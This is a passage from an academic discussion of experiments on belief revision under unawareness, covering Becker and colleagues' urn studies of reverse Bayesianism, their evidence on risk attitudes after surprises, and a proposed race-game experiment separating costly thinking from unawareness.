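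The true probabilities of the old prizes fell from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, so their ratio stayed at two to three. On average, participants lowered both estimates and kept the ratio about the same. Becker and colleagues found a statistically significant change in the ratio in only one of four groups, the one that received a warning and then saw the high prize. In that group, 61 of 100 people moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, mostly by small amounts.

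The rule describes the average better than it describes individuals. Only 68 of 343 participants kept exactly the same ratio. The experiment also made the rule easy to follow, since keeping the ratio was correct and everyone could see that the old balls were still in the urn. The experiment therefore doesn't test disputed cases like the knight sacrifice, where a discovery bears on the old possibilities.

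It is also hard to tell whether participants were unaware of a third prize. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 1. They would have given the same estimates whether they had never thought of another prize or had thought of one and given it probability zero.

#### Expecting colours not yet seen

In the second experiment by Becker and colleagues, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns without knowing which colours were possible. After each draw, they estimated the share of every colour they had seen and of "any other" colour. The ratios between known colours again showed no significant change when a new one appeared, once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But in one task, 46 of 169 participants kept the ratio by leaving both old estimates unchanged, possibly because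 a button let them fill in their previous answers.

Participants expected new colours less as they drew more marbles, although about a third still expected one after 30 draws. When a new colour appeared, they gave it and the remaining unknown colours a larger total share than they had given all unknown colours before. De Canson's player would have divided the old share without enlarging it. Becker and colleagues attribute the increase to unpacking, the tendency to judge a possibility more likely when someone describes it in parts. Part of the increase may be reasonable, because drawing an unfamiliar colour is evidence that such colours are more common than they had thought.

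The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds the qualification that people eventually abandon the old relationships and form a completely different view if those relationships may have changed. The design of a registered experiment, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, could produce this. Participants draw 40 marbles in each of three parts, knowing that the urn's contents may change after the 30th, 20th or 10th draw. Someone who then drops her old ratios isn't violating reverse Bayesianism in any interesting sense, because she has an ordinary reason to think that her earlier draws came from a different urn.

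### Whether surprises change attitudes to risk

Becker and colleagues' first experiment also provides some indirect evidence about Karni and Vierø's assumption that discoveries leave attitudes to known lotteries unchanged. The researchers asked participants for the lowest price at which they would sell the right to a draw from the urn.

Before the surprise, participants who had received no warning asked for about 110 tokens for a draw worth 146 on average (76% of its value). Afterwards, they asked for 86 tokens for a draw worth about 120 if the new prize was low (72%), and 154 tokens for a draw worth about 192 if it was high (80%). These percentages show no sign of a large change in caution, but participants didn't know the true averages, and no comparison group learned of the same change without being surprised.

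Participants who had received the warning asked for more from the start, about 138 and 135 tokens in the two groups. These participants resemble players who suspect that an unknown move exists. Becker and colleagues conclude that "hope seems to dominate fear" when people face the unknown, but add that asking for a selling price tends to produce higher valuations of more uncertain prospects. Asking for a buying price might give the opposite impression.

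The researchers measured attitudes to ordinary lotteries only once, after the urn task, so they can't tell whether any individual's attitude changed. A direct test would offer people the same lotteries, with known odds, before and after a surprise, and give a control group the same choices without the surprise.

### An experiment to separate costly thinking from unawareness

None of these experiments varies both the cost of thinking and what participants have in mind. The following design is an original suggestion for varying both in the 15-square race game.

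Each participant moves first from square 3, against a program that never makes a mistake. All the ordinary moves lose, but on her first turn only, she can also move four squares to 7, which lets her win if she plays correctly from there. Half of the participants get instructions that list this move. The others get instructions that explain only the ordinary moves and are not presented as complete, but the program accepts a four if someone types it.

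Every participant can enter a first move into a calculator, which shows whether that move would win with best play. Within each half, some participants use it free and others pay for each use. The fee changes only the cost of a computation, like Halpern and Pass's idea of giving players a counter for the rounds. After ten games, the experimenter mentions the four-square move to everyone without saying whether it is good.

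| Instructions | Calculator | Predicted use of the move before the mention | Predicted effect of the mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the move | free | high | little |
| List the move | costly | lower | little |
| Leave it out | free | very low | rises to the level of the first group |
| Leave it out | costly | very low | rises only to the level of the second group |

If unawareness is a separate obstacle, a free calculator should help participants who know of the move much more than those who don't. If unawareness is only a matter of computing being hard, participants with the calculator should start trying unlisted numbers and find the four by themselves. The share who do so would measure how much unawareness easier computation can remove.

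Mentioning the move is also a hint, since participants may wonder why the experimenter brought it up. The groups that already knew of the move control for this. If use of the move rises by 10 percentage points among them and by 40 among those who hadn't known of it, about 30 points come from learning that the move exists. The result would apply only to moves that participants can easily understand once they hear of them. A player who needs a new concept to understand a move might gain nothing from a one-sentence mention.
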